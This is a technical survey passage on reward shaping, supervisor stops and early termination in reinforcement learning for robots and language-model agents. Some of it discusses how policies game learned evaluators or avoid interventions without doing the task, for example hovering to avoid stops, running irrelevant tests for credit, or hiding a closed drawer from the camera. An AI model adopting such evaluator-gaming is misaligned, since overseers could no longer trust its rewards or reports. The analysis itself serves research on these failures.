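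The usual guarantee can fail when episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an attempt of N steps. Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The final potential can change the best policy because it depends on where the episode ends, whereas the starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does.

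In Grześ's example, an agent in a state with a potential of 0 chooses between two goals. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, shaping raises the reward for the first goal to 990 and the reward for the second to 109.9. The agent prefers the wrong goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including at a time limit. A state where one episode ends can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. An earlier proposal removed the shaping reward from the last step, but then the potential of the second-to-last state remains in the total instead.

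The correction can look odd because it can make the shaping reward negative on the step that completes the task. Suppose Φ is the fraction of the way the middle drawer is open, and the last movement takes it from 0.9 to 1. The shaping reward for that movement is 0.09 with an uncorrected final potential, but −0.9 with the correction. The agent still earns the task's own reward for success, and the −0.9 offsets the shaping reward it received on earlier steps. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each step normally subtracts the potential added on the step before, but no step follows the last one to subtract the final potential.

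An agent can likewise receive a positive shaping reward for a bad ending. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent has to get coffee without breaking any decorations. Its potential is −0.9 before it has the coffee, and γ is 0.9. Breaking a decoration ends the episode, so the potential rises to 0 and the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.9. If it stood still forever, it would receive 0.09 per step, which also has a discounted total of 0.9. The agent therefore gains nothing overall by breaking the decoration, but an agent that has not yet learned accurate values may be misled for a while.

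Some researchers deliberately give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode because they continue to steer exploration, which speeds up learning.

Bahrpeyma points out that engineers who use a learned evaluator as the potential have to set it to zero at terminal states in code, because training won't produce that value. A good success classifier scores a successful ending near 1, the top of its range.

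If the evaluator is retrained, the shaping terms still cancel as long as the code uses the scores that were current when the agent left each state and when it arrived at the next one. They don't cancel if the code later updates only one of the two scores in a stored step. Updating both to the newest version gives a valid shaping reward for that version, but the reward then keeps changing as the agent learns.

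### When the change in score is the whole reward

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AcceRL*, train robot policies partly on video predicted by a world model. A success classifier M estimates the probability of success from the predicted images, and the reward for each step is the change in that estimate:

r = M(o′) − M(o)

Here o and o′ are the predicted observations before and after the step. The same classifier signals when to end the imagined attempt. The paper describes this reward as potential-based and says it helps keep the best policy unchanged.

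The theorem applies to rewards added to a task reward, so it doesn't justify that claim. In AcceRL's imagined attempts, the change in score is the only reward. If the formula included γ and the final potential were set to zero, every attempt from the same start would have the same return, −M(o₀), and the agent would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. The reward is useful only because the return still includes the final score.

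Without discounting, all the scores in between cancel, and an attempt of T steps earns:

M(o_T) − M(o₀)

The policy can't change the starting score, so training pushes it to maximise the final score, even when that score is wrong. Suppose the robot arm is meant to open the middle drawer and starts with a score of 0.05. Opening the middle drawer raises the score to 0.85, but opening the upper drawer raises it to 0.95. The correct attempt therefore earns 0.80 and the wrong one earns 0.90. Rewarding each small change in the score guides the policy during the attempt, but the wrong attempt still earns more.

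Lu and colleagues use γ = 0.99, which changes this only slightly. The discounted return is a weighted average of the scores after each step, minus the starting score. They used imagined attempts of two and eight steps, in which the final score has 99% and 93% of the weight, respectively. If the classifier hasn't signalled an ending by the last step, the algorithm adds the estimated value of the rewards that would have followed.

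On one group of simulated tasks, AcceRL needed about 200 times fewer real interactions with the simulator to reach a similar average return when it used a world model. The comparison doesn't show how much the reward formula contributed, since the version without a world model also had no imagined attempts to learn from. The researchers kept retraining the classifier on rewards from real attempts, which can correct an error once the policy has made it during one.

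Rewarding changes in the score weakens the biases that come from giving a reward at every step. An arm that holds still keeps the same score and receives no reward, so it gains little by waiting and avoids no penalty by ending the episode early. But ending the episode still prevents the agent from losing reward if the score would later have fallen. Suppose the arm opens the drawer and the score rises to 0.9, but the drawer then slides halfway shut and the score falls to 0.5. If the episode continues through the fall, the agent loses 0.4 in reward. If the classifier ends the episode at 0.9, the agent keeps the full reward and never learns that it should have held on to the handle.

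## Does the agent learn the task or only how to avoid being stopped?

People, as well as classifiers, end attempts. An engineer might press the emergency stop because a robot arm is about to hit the cabinet frame. The agent can learn from the stop that its behaviour was unacceptable, but not what it should have done instead.

In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a sidewalk robot to avoid being stopped by a person, without any task reward. The person followed the robot with a remote control and took over when it hit something or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. They trained a neural network on 17.4 km of driving with 1,926 stops to predict from a camera image which planned turns would lead to a stop. The robot then chose the turns with the lowest predicted risk of a stop. On new sidewalks it travelled an average of 87.5 m between stops, compared with 13.4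 m for behavioural cloning.

Kahn and colleagues argue that a robot that learns to avoid being stopped will also perform the task. This was nearly true on a sidewalk, partly because the robot chose only its heading, so it couldn't stand still to avoid being stopped. A robot arm that is supposed to open a drawer has more freedom. If it never touches the cabinet, a supervisor watching for collisions has no reason to stop it, even though it hasn't opened the drawer.

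### A passenger who loses patience

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study an agent that has a task reward and an observer who can stop it, such as a passenger in a self-driving car. They call their model the Termination Markov Decision Process, or TerMDP. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards.) Each action has a cost c to the observer, which the agent can't observe, and the costs add up. The probability of a stop at step h is:

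p_h = σ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_h − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The constant b represents the observer's patience. In the researchers' driving game, b is 6 and each coin the car collects adds 1 to the passenger's cost. The chance of a stop at each step is 0.25% with no coins, 4.7% after three and 50% after six. Good behaviour can have a negative cost, which offsets earlier mistakes. After a stop, all rewards are zero.

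A lane change that a passenger tolerates on a smooth ride can make them stop a rough one. The agent therefore needs to consider the accumulated cost as well as the current state. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that these two are enough to choose the best action. In their experiments, they counted only recent costs because passengers forget earlier ones.

To estimate the costs, the algorithm looks for values that make the record of stops as likely as possible. It maximises:

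Σ log(1 − p) over steps without a stop + Σ log p over steps with a stop − λ Σ c²

The last term discourages extreme costs. Steps without a stop are also evidence about costs. If the car changes lanes hundreds of times and the passenger rarely objects, the estimated cost of a lane change falls. If the car always collects a coin when it changes lanes, the algorithm can't separate the cost of the lane change from the cost of collecting the coin until the car does one without the other.

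Tennenholtz and colleagues also derived confidence bounds on how far each estimated cost is likely to be from the true cost. The bound for an action in a given state shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried it, so four times as many tries halve the bound. Costs are harder to estimate when a stop is very unlikely or almost certain. The first coin raises the chance of a stop only from 0.25% to 0.67%, which takes much more data to detect than the seventh coin's increase from 50% to 73%.

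The algorithm subtracts this uncertainty from the estimated cost, which gives an action the agent has rarely tried a lower cost. The agent is then more likely to try it again and collect better evidence. Otherwise, one unlucky stop could make the agent avoid a harmless action permanently.

For larger problems, the researchers built a version called TermPG. It trains three neural networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate. It also discounts future reward by the estimated probability of avoiding a stop, so the discount factor is about 0.95 after three coins and 0.5 after six. The basic version has no separate penalty for a stop, so the agent avoids annoying the passenger only because a stop would prevent it from earning more reward.

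The driving game, Backseat Driver, has an endless five-lane road and rewards overtaking. In one version, the passenger dislikes coins. In the other, the passenger is a classifier that the researchers trained on 512 stops. Five people watched recorded drives and made these stops when the driving seemed uncomfortable, often because the car kept switching lanes for no reason. The table shows average reward over five training runs.

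| Method | Passenger dislikes coins | Passenger modelled on people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| With a fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG with a penalty for estimated cost | 6.0 | 11.8 |

When the passenger was modelled on people, TermPG's lead over the fixed penalty was small compared with the variation between runs. Penalising the estimated cost directly helped in this version but hurt in the coin version. The changing discount factor helped in both, since TermPG's scores fell to 6.9 and 5.9 with a constant one. The evidence for subtracting uncertainty was weaker. Removing that step lowered the score to 7.8 in the coin version and from 8.2 to 1.3 in the arcade game Breakout, but raised it to 8.8 in the version modelled on people.

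These scores measure reward for overtaking rather than comfort. Nobody judged the trained agent's driving, so it may have learned to satisfy the classifier better than it would satisfy the people who supplied the stops.

Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding stops and earning reward are aligned, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more reward. They assume that the agent receives a task reward that is never negative. If every step had a negative reward, termination bias would make being stopped attractive.

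### Many ways to avoid a stop

Without a task reward, avoiding stops can become the agent's whole objective. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave a reward of −1 to the step before a person intervened and 0 to every other step. They reasoned that people often find it easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well, so their method doesn't require good corrections. But it assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the agent's actions are worse.

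Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, examined what happens when the stops cover only some of the possible mistakes. They describe a policy by d(s, a), the share of its time that it spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor stops that action, the policy's stop rate is a weighted average:

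stop rate = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

The possible values of d form a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. Because the stop rate is a weighted average, the policies with the lowest rate lie together on one face, edge or corner. Only the best policy has the lowest rate if the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one. If the supervisor stops just one bad action in one state, the lowest-rate policies fill a large face that includes both good and useless ones.

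Suppose a robot arm's task is to open the middle drawer, and a supervisor stops it only when it pulls the upper drawer. The arm can avoid every stop by opening the middle drawer, waving in the air or staying still. All three earn an RLIF reward of 0, the highest possible, so the reward does not favor opening the middle drawer.

Pronovost and colleagues showed this with a simulated lunar lander. A simple rule stopped the lander if it descended too fast near the ground. The policies trained with RLIF avoided stops by staying away from the ground, and their behaviour varied a lot between training runs. In another test, RLIF trained a simulated two-legged runner that bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

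### Staying close to a prior policy

The researchers' remedy is residual intervention fine-tuning, or RIFT. It starts from a prior policy, usually one trained by behavioural cloning, and penalises departures from it. The policy maximises the discounted sum of:

−φ(s, a) − ω KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term penalises stops. The second is a penalty, weighted by a constant ω, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities, π, have moved from the prior's, π₀. For a policy that always takes action a in state s, the divergence there is −log π₀(a | s). Suppose the prior descends with probability 0.6 and hovers with probability 0.1. The penalty per step is then 0.51ω for always descending and 2.30ω for always hovering, so RIFT favours descending when neither action leads to a stop.

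In theory, this objective produces a policy that is stopped less often than the prior, unless the prior's stop rate was already as low as possible. The guarantee doesn't cover success at the task, but RIFT usually improved that too in the experiments. The lander trained with RIFT landed under the same rule that had led the RLIF lander to stay away from the ground. When the researchers made the rule so strict that it would have stopped the expert, the RIFT lander adapted by approaching more slowly than the expert or the prior and sometimes circling back for a second attempt.

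Pronovost and colleagues also used a simulated supervisor that stopped any action much worse than the expert's. RIFT succeeded in 99% of attempts and RLIF in 62%. When each stop came 32 steps late, RLIF's success rate fell to 1%, presumably because it penalised the wrong actions, while RIFT's stayed at 99%. Stopping acceptable behaviour hurt RIFT more than late stops did. When a typical successful attempt had a 99% chance of at least one false stop, RIFT succeeded 61% of the time, about the same as RLIF.

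RIFT depends on the prior for information about the task that the stops leave out. With a prior that chooses every action equally often, RIFT has the same objective as RLIF. The researchers also tested a prior trained only to avoid stops. This prior succeeded in almost half of its attempts, and RIFT barely changed the success rate because the prior contained no information beyond what was in the stops.

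A misleading prior could be worse. If the arm's prior usually pulls the upper drawer and the supervisor stops only collisions, RIFT would probably keep pulling that drawer. Pronovost and colleagues proved that whenever the stops leave more than one pattern of behaviour possible, any fixed rule for choosing among them will choose badly for some task.

### When people step in

Pronovost and colleagues used only simulated supervisors, and their theory assumes that the chance of a stop depends on the current state and action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The researchers rated the arm's actions with a separately trained value function and found that its actions were about as good when people took over as at other times. People tended to take over after the estimated value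 had stalled or fallen for several steps.

In held-out test data, a rule based on recent progress identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on the current action. The progress-based rule was still crude, because fewer than one in five of the interventions it predicted happened.

These results support the TerMDP's assumption that stops depend on history, although its accumulated cost isn't quite the same as a lack of progress. They also suggest that many people would stop a lander that hovered forever, in which case an agent trained with RLIF couldn't avoid intervention just by hovering. But the people in the study were supposed to watch for insufficient progress as well as failure. A supervisor concerned only with safety might let the lander hover.

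RLIF failed to learn either of two simulated tasks when four people supervised it, with a limit of 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other. A method that also received a task reward failed too, so RLIF's reward may not have been the main problem.

Some researchers now train a model to intervene in place of a human supervisor. *UniIntervene* (2026) presents one that detects stalled progress and takes corrective action, and suggests that robots lose more training time to unproductive exploration than to catastrophic failure. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the intervening model keeps learning alongside the policy, while a person stands by for safety. A policy trained to avoid such a model's interventions could also learn to avoid good behaviour that the model misclassifies as failure.

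### A penalty that nobody set

RIFT treats a stop as a truncation. To show why, Pronovost and colleagues fine-tuned the lunar lander with the reward for a stop set to zero and each stop marked as a termination. The zero reward should have kept the policy close to the prior, but the policy learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed.

The training objective also rewards the policy for taking actions that the prior favours, and a termination cuts off all such reward from later steps. Suppose the future reward is worth 5 and γ is 0.99. Ignoring any other reward on the current step, the update targets are:

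| Reward for a stop | No stop | Stop marked as truncation | Stop marked as termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as in the test | 4.95 | 4.95 | 0 |
| −1, as in RIFT | 4.95 | 3.95 | −1 |

With truncation, the penalty for a stop is exactly what the researchers chose, 0 or 1. Termination raises the effective penalty to 4.95 or 5.95, which can outweigh the reward for staying close to the prior.

Truncation removes this extra penalty but doesn't define the task. If avoiding stops is the only objective, a hovering lander still earns the maximum reward of 0.

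### Part of the problem or evidence about it

Tennenholtz and colleagues set the future value to zero after a stop, while Pronovost and colleagues keep it. Both choices make sense because the stops mean different things. In a TerMDP, the passenger's preferences are part of the problem the agent must solve, and when the passenger ends the ride, the remaining reward is lost. The best policy may accept some risk of a stop to earn more reward. Near the end of a ride, when little reward remains, it may ignore the passenger's preferences altogether.

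Pronovost and colleagues treat stops as incomplete evidence about a task whose reward is unknown. An engineer who stops the arm during training still wants it to open the drawer on the next attempt. Counting the stop as the loss of all future reward would overstate the engineer's objection, and the arm might learn to stay still.

The TerMDP therefore suits an engineer who has a reliable task reward and an observer who can actually lose patience, while RIFT suits one who has no task reward but does have a reasonably good prior policy. Pronovost and colleagues point out that engineers can also add any part of the task reward they know to RIFT's objective. For the lander, even a small reward for touching down would make landing better than hovering.

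## What is lost when an attempt is stopped before it finishes?

An early stop can also save money. A language-model agent works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or looking up a customer's order, and reading the results. One attempt can last more than 100 turns and use hundreds of thousands of tokens, the pieces of words that the model reads and writes. Several training systems from 2025 and 2026 therefore estimate partway through whether an attempt is worth continuing. Unlike a robot's success classifier, which stops an attempt when the task already looks done, these systems stop attempts before the outcome is known. They may stop an attempt that would have recovered, or give it an incorrect predicted reward.

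### Groups with nothing to teach

GRPO, a common training algorithm for language models, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, usually eight or sixteen attempts at the same task. As in World-Env, a group in which every attempt gets the same reward doesn't change the policy. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, found this in about 40% of groups when they trained an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Generating the attempts took about 95% of the training time, so much of that time was spent on attempts that didn't change the policy.

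Their method tries to detect these groups early. Each group has eight attempts of up to 30 actions. After ten actions, the code counts the fewest insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one attempt's sequence of actions into another's, and divides that count by the length of the longer sequence. If the average over all pairs is below 0.12, or roughly one different action in ten, the code stops the whole group and leaves it out of the update. The stopped attempts get no reward, so this step can't introduce incorrect rewards.

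The stopping rule can still discard useful groups. In a test on 100 groups whose attempts had all run to the end, it would have stopped 21. In 17 of these, every attempt ended with the same reward. The other four contained both successes and failures, so the agent could have learned from them. In all four, the attempts began by searching drawers in the same fixed order, so they looked alike before they diverged.

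Over four pairs of training runs, the rule cut training time by 10.7%. The agents succeeded on 44.0% of held-out tasks, compared with 41.5% without the rule, but this difference is not statistically significant. Zhai and Wang suggest that the difference came from larger updates, because leaving out the uninformative groups made the average gradient about 16% larger. This explanation is doubtful because their optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which should cancel most of a uniform increase.

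### Rewarding the predicted result

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) introduces Precog-RM, which stops individual attempts and uses each one's predicted result as its reward. An existing text model turns every action and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network then combines these lists into a single point that represents the attempt so far. The researchers trained this network to place successful attempts at a task near one another and away from the failures.

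To judge attempts at a new task, Precog-RM needs a few finished ones. It averages the points of the successes and the points of the failures, and measures the distance from the new attempt to each average:

p(success) = exp(−d_success) / (exp(−d_success) + exp(−d_failure))

If an attempt is a distance of 1.0 from the average success and 2.5 from the average failure, p is 0.82. With a threshold of 0.8, the attempt stops and gets a reward of 1. It would stop with a reward of 0 if p fell below 0.2. An attempt that never crosses either limit runs to the end and gets its true reward.

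One wrong prediction can change the credit of every attempt in a group. Suppose one of four attempts would succeed, so the true rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, and the successful attempt should get a credit of 0.75, its reward minus the average. If Precog-RM stops that attempt as a predicted failure, all four rewards are 0 and the group provides no training signal. If it also predicts success for one of the failures, that failure gets 0.75 and the attempt that would have succeeded gets −0.25.

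Gill and colleagues trained a customer-service agent for an online shop in groups of 16 attempts. They could force the first few attempts in each group to finish, which guaranteed some true rewards. Precog-RM used finished attempts from the current training run for comparison, either alone or together with a larger model's earlier attempts at the same tasks. The table shows the average and standard deviation over three runs. Before training, the agent succeeded 20.8% of the time.

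| Threshold | Forced to finish | Comparison attempts | Computation saved | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stops | All 16 | None | 0% | 35.0% ± 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | Current run | 10.1% | 35.6% ± 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 4 | Current run | 25.3% | 32.2% ± 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 0 | Current run | 35.5% | 32.8% ± 6.1 |
| 0.65 | 0 | Current run | 43.0% | 30.8% ± 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | Also collected beforehand | 47.3% | 31.9% ± 3.7 |
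| 0.7 | 0 | Also collected beforehand | 63.0% | 28.3% ± 3.4 |

The researchers emphasise the 47.3% saving because the success rate in that row is within one standard deviation of the rate without early stops. But with three runs per setting, a real loss of three points could easily look like chance, and five of the six settings scored below full attempts. The agent in that row kept about 78% of the improvement that full training gave. The savings also don't account for the attempts collected beforehand.

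The average reward during training barely reflected these losses. Late in training it was 0.29 to 0.37 with early stops and 0.30 without them, which Gill and colleagues take as a sign that the predicted rewards did not bias training. That average probably includes the predicted rewards, in which case an evaluator that overrated the agent would also keep it high. Gill and colleagues measured the errors more directly by replaying Precog-RM on attempts that had run to the end. At a threshold of 0.8, the predictions made a group's average reward 0.04 too low overall, with a mean absolute error of 0.16 to 0.18.

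### Why false stops weaken early credit

So far, the only reason to stop has been to save computation. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, argue that letting a stuck attempt continue can also damage learning. Their agents solve puzzles by asking questions, but often lose track of what they have learned and start asking useless ones. The researchers' method, T3, stops an attempt when progress stalls. In a task where the agent tests inputs to identify hidden logic circuits from a list of candidates, this means three turns in a row that rule out none of them.

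The argument depends on how training assigns credit to an action. Many algorithms with a value function use this formula:

credit at step t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, where δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Each δ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the value function predicted. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the credit reaches. If an agent asks a good question and then gets stuck, the estimated value falls during the useless turns, and those falls count against the good question. Zou and colleagues show that the expected credit for a step before the agent gets stuck is at most:

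γ(S_pre − κρ S_tail)

S_pre is the sum of the weights (γλ)ʲ over the steps before the agent gets stuck, and S_tail is the sum over the useless steps afterwards. When γλ is close to 1, each sum is close to the number of steps it covers. The estimated value falls by at least κρ, on average, with each useless step. Cutting off those steps raises the expected credit by at least γκρ S_tail, so a longer useless ending does more harm.

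The researchers conclude that a long enough ending makes the credit negative. Their bound can't prove this, because S_pre is at least 1 and the estimated value, which lies between 0 and 1, can fall by at most 1 in total. The credit can still become negative, since early steps usually gain much less than the bound allows. In failed attempts at two of their tasks, the measured credit for early tokens drifted below zero, and T3 reduced the drift.

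A false stop cuts off useful steps instead. Suppose γ and λ are both 1. The agent asks a good question when the estimated value is 0.3, and three turns later the value has reached 0.4. The credit for the question then depends on what happens next:

| What happens next | Credit for the question |
|---|---|
| The agent gets stuck for 20 turns, and each lowers the value by 0.01 | −0.1 |
| The attempt stops, and the algorithm keeps the estimated value of 0.4 | 0.1 |
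| The attempt continues and succeeds, with a reward of 1 | 0.7 |
| The attempt stops and counts as a failure, with a reward of 0 | −0.3 |
| The attempt stops and counts as a failure, with a reward of −1 | −1.3 |

Stopping with the value kept gives the question a credit of 0.1. Without the stop, the credit would have been −0.1 if the agent was about to get stuck and 0.7 if it was about to succeed. In the second case, the question still gets a little credit, but the agent never learns how much it helped. Counting the false stop as a failure is worse, because training then discourages the question. False stops especially affect exploratory questions, because their benefit often appears only several turns later.

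Zou and colleagues also tried stopping attempts at random, which ignores progress and so produces many false stops. They trained agents on the circuit task with PPO, a standard algorithm that uses a value function. The agents solved 61.7% of the puzzles after training on full attempts and 77.8% with T3. With a 10% chance of a random stop at each turn, they solved 69.0%, so even random stopping helped a little at this rate. With a 20% chance, they solved 57.5%. With a 50% chance, which would let only one attempt in eight get past its third turn, they solved 13.2%.

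In a task about guessing a person's taste in films, stopping attempts at random with a 50% chance each turn ended about as many attempts as T3 did. The agents scored 44.7% with random stops, 49.0% with T3 and 42.0% with full attempts. T3's rule for this task compared the agent's guesses with the right answer, an advantage that many learned evaluators lack.

T3 normally waits for several stalled turns before stopping an attempt, because the detector may mistake a useful turn for a stalled one. If it did so for 20% of useful turns, and its errors were independent, it would be wrong about three in a row only 0.8% of the time. But a detector that handled one kind of question badly might be wrong all three times. The paper's bound on false stops also assumes independent random errors, although it allows for some consistent bias.

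Waiting longer before stopping also keeps more useless turns. On the circuit task, stopping after four stalled turns gave 79.3%, compared with 69.2% after two. On the film task, waiting for seven turns removed the whole benefit. PPO with T3 needed about a third fewer tokens than PPO with full attempts to reach the same training reward on the circuit task.

### Signals from the policy's own uncertainty

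Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, trained language models to solve maths problems, where an attempt is one written solution of up to 8,192 tokens. Their method looks for signs of trouble in the probabilities that the model already computes as it writes. The model picks each token at random according to these probabilities, and ESPO measures how far the choice was from the model's favourite:

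g = log p(favourite token) − log p(chosen token)

If the favourite had a probability of 0.6 and the model happened to choose a token with 0.1, g is 1.79. If it chose the favourite, g is 0. ESPO rescales these gaps and keeps a running average z, which gives recent tokens more weight. It stops the solution when:

z > β × max(V, 0.2)

V is the value function's estimate for the solution so far, so a promising solution can contain more unlikely choices before the code stops the attempt. The code adjusts β to stop about a quarter of attempts. A stopped attempt terminates with a reward of −1.

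With a 7-billion-parameter model, ESPO used 22% fewer tokens than ordinary PPO and raised average accuracy on three maths tests from 71.2% to 73.2%. With a smaller model, it used 13% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 57.0% to 59.1%. On AIME 2024, one of the three tests, the larger model scored 46.3% with ESPO and 45.3% with PPO. It scored 42.4% when attempts were stopped at random equally often. Removing any one of the value function, the gaps or the penalty also brought the score below PPO's. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

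To count false stops, Li and colleagues let the model finish each solution that ESPO would have stopped, but kept the extra tokens out of training. They report a false-stop rate of 2.7% and describe it both as a share of all attempts and as a share of the correct ones. If it is a share of all attempts and ESPO stopped a quarter of them, about one stop in nine cut off a solution that would have been correct. Each falsely stopped attempt got a reward of −1.

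ESPO can also miss the model's confident errors. If the model gives a wrong step a probability of 0.95 and chooses it, g is 0, just as it is for a correct step. Only the value function might then signal a problem, by lowering the threshold.

In Selective Rollout, a confident policy may make eight nearly identical attempts whether it is right or wrong. In the test on 100 groups, the rule stopped seven groups in which every attempt would have succeeded and ten in which every attempt would have failed. The rule can't distinguish the two kinds of group, but this doesn't matter because it drops both. When ESPO misses a confident error, the solution runs to the end, which wastes tokens, but a check of the final answer still gives the correct reward.

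An evaluator trained on outcomes, such as Precog-RM, can catch a confident error that resembles earlier failures, but it also makes confident errors, which become rewards. When Gill and colleagues tested it on simulated medical interviews, its predictions were little better than chance, yet with a threshold of 0.8 it would have stopped a quarter of the attempts. Some of the interview outcomes were impossible to predict. When the researchers had the same models repeat only the final diagnosis, 17% to 34% of the interviews, depending on the model, led to a real mixture of right and wrong answers.

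*The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) applies early stopping to simulated robots and other control tasks. It uses off-policy algorithms, which store past steps and train on them repeatedly, so useless steps waste time when the agent takes them and again when the algorithm reuses them. Its method, LEAST, decides when to stop from statistics on gradients and on Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state. LEAST made several algorithms learn more efficiently on two standard sets of tasks. Because Q-values are learned from reward, LEAST doesn't rely only on the policy's uncertainty. But the Q-values may be poor estimates for states the agent has rarely visited, and stopping there would prevent the agent from collecting the experience that could correct them.

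### Why noisy rewards can still work

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Contextual Early Reward (CER), which stops every attempt still running after 40 turns and rewards the work so far, rather than trying to pick the right moment to stop. The agent fixes bugs in real software, and the true measure of success is whether its changes pass a set of tests at the end.

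Before training, a stronger language model compares earlier attempts at each bug with their test results and writes a list of scoring criteria. One criterion might be whether the agent reproduced the bug before changing any code. During training, another model scores each unfinished attempt on these criteria. The reward is the weighted average:

s = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each r is the score on one criterion and each w is its weight. The researchers searched for the weights that best reproduced the ranking given by the tests. Training then compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group.

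Agents trained with CER fixed 51.6% of the test bugs, compared with 49.7% for agents trained on full attempts and true test results. The difference is small, and the reported margins of error don't include variation between training runs. CER also used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, but this figure excludes the earlier attempts, which had to run to the end, and the work of writing the criteria.

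In a third version, every attempt ran to the end and received its true test result, but the algorithm updated the policy only on the first 40 turns. These agents fixed 49.8% of the bugs, so leaving the later turns out of the updates did little harm. One reason may be that the agents rarely abandoned a wrong idea about the cause of a bug, so the later turns contained few recoveries to learn from.

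CER's success is surprising because its rewards often disagreed with the final tests. Among 21,938 pairs of attempts in which one did better on those tests, CER ranked the better one higher only 60.9% of the time, counting ties as errors. Some disagreements may not be mistakes, since an agent can do good work for 40 turns and still fail later. Even if they all were, random errors would partly cancel, and the rewards would still favour the better attempt more often than not.

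Yao and colleagues show that when errors are independent and have no consistent direction, averaging over B groups shrinks their effect on the update by a factor of √B. Their training used 16 groups per update, so the random error would be about a quarter as large as with one group. Comparing attempts within a group also removes errors shared by every attempt in the group. If the evaluator scores every attempt at a bug 0.2 too high, the group's average also rises by 0.2, so each attempt's difference from the average stays the same.

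CER also got information from groups whose attempts the tests could not tell apart. Training on full attempts discarded 34.3% of groups because all their attempts received the same reward, compared with 9.9% for CER. Like World-Env's graded scores, CER's criteria can rank two failed attempts, for example by favouring the one that found the right file.

Averaging doesn't help with errors that always favour the same behaviour. If the criteria give too much credit for running tests, agents could learn to spend their 40 turns running tests unrelated to the bug, and larger batches would only reinforce that behaviour more consistently. An overall agreement rate of 60.9% can't show whether the errors are random or tend to favour the same behaviour.

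The evaluator's errors can also change as the policy learns. Its criteria came from earlier attempts and may stop being useful. For example, once every attempt starts by reproducing the bug, checking for this no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. The remaining differences may then depend more on criteria that the evaluator judges badly. During CER's training, the evaluator's agreement with the tests varied between 53.9% and 70.1%. Success on validation bugs was still rising when training ended, from 57.8% after 384 steps to 58.7% after 512, so any harmful drift had not yet outweighed the benefits. Longer training could give a different result.

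Precog-RM worked fairly well on agents that were not in its training data. When it was trained on data from two language models, it ranked a randomly chosen success by a third model above a randomly chosen failure about 84% of the time, compared with about 86% when the data included that model. On unfamiliar kinds of task, it did no better than a network with random weights. None of these agents had been trained against Precog-RM, so the test doesn't show how well it works once a policy learns to exploit its mistakes.

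Precog-RM can update its comparison attempts as the policy changes, but it uses only attempts that finish. Unless it forces some to finish, the only ones that do are those it was unsure about. It stops an attempt that it confidently misjudges, so the mistake goes unnoticed and the true result never enters the comparison. Forcing four attempts in each group of 16 to finish reveals some of these mistakes, and similar checks on completed attempts can help with other learned evaluators. At a threshold of 0.7, forcing these attempts to finish reduced the saving from 35.5% to 25.3% without raising the average score, although three runs per setting are too few to rule out a benefit.

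## Why can an accurate evaluator still produce a bad policy?

Testing an evaluator on finished attempts measures its accuracy on the policy's current behaviour, but training then changes that behaviour. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a distribution shift, because the reward model has to score answers from a policy that grows less and less like the one that produced its training data.

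### Low error, high regret

Regret is the true reward that the best policy would earn minus the true reward that the trained policy earns. As Luo and colleagues note, Fluri, Lang and colleagues showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that a low prediction error need not mean low regret. Three kinds of attempt are enough to illustrate this. Suppose the robot arm opens the middle drawer about half the time, and once in a thousand attempts its gripper hides the closed drawer from the camera:

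| Attempt | Share of attempts | True reward | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer | 49.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary failure | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Hides the closed drawer | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

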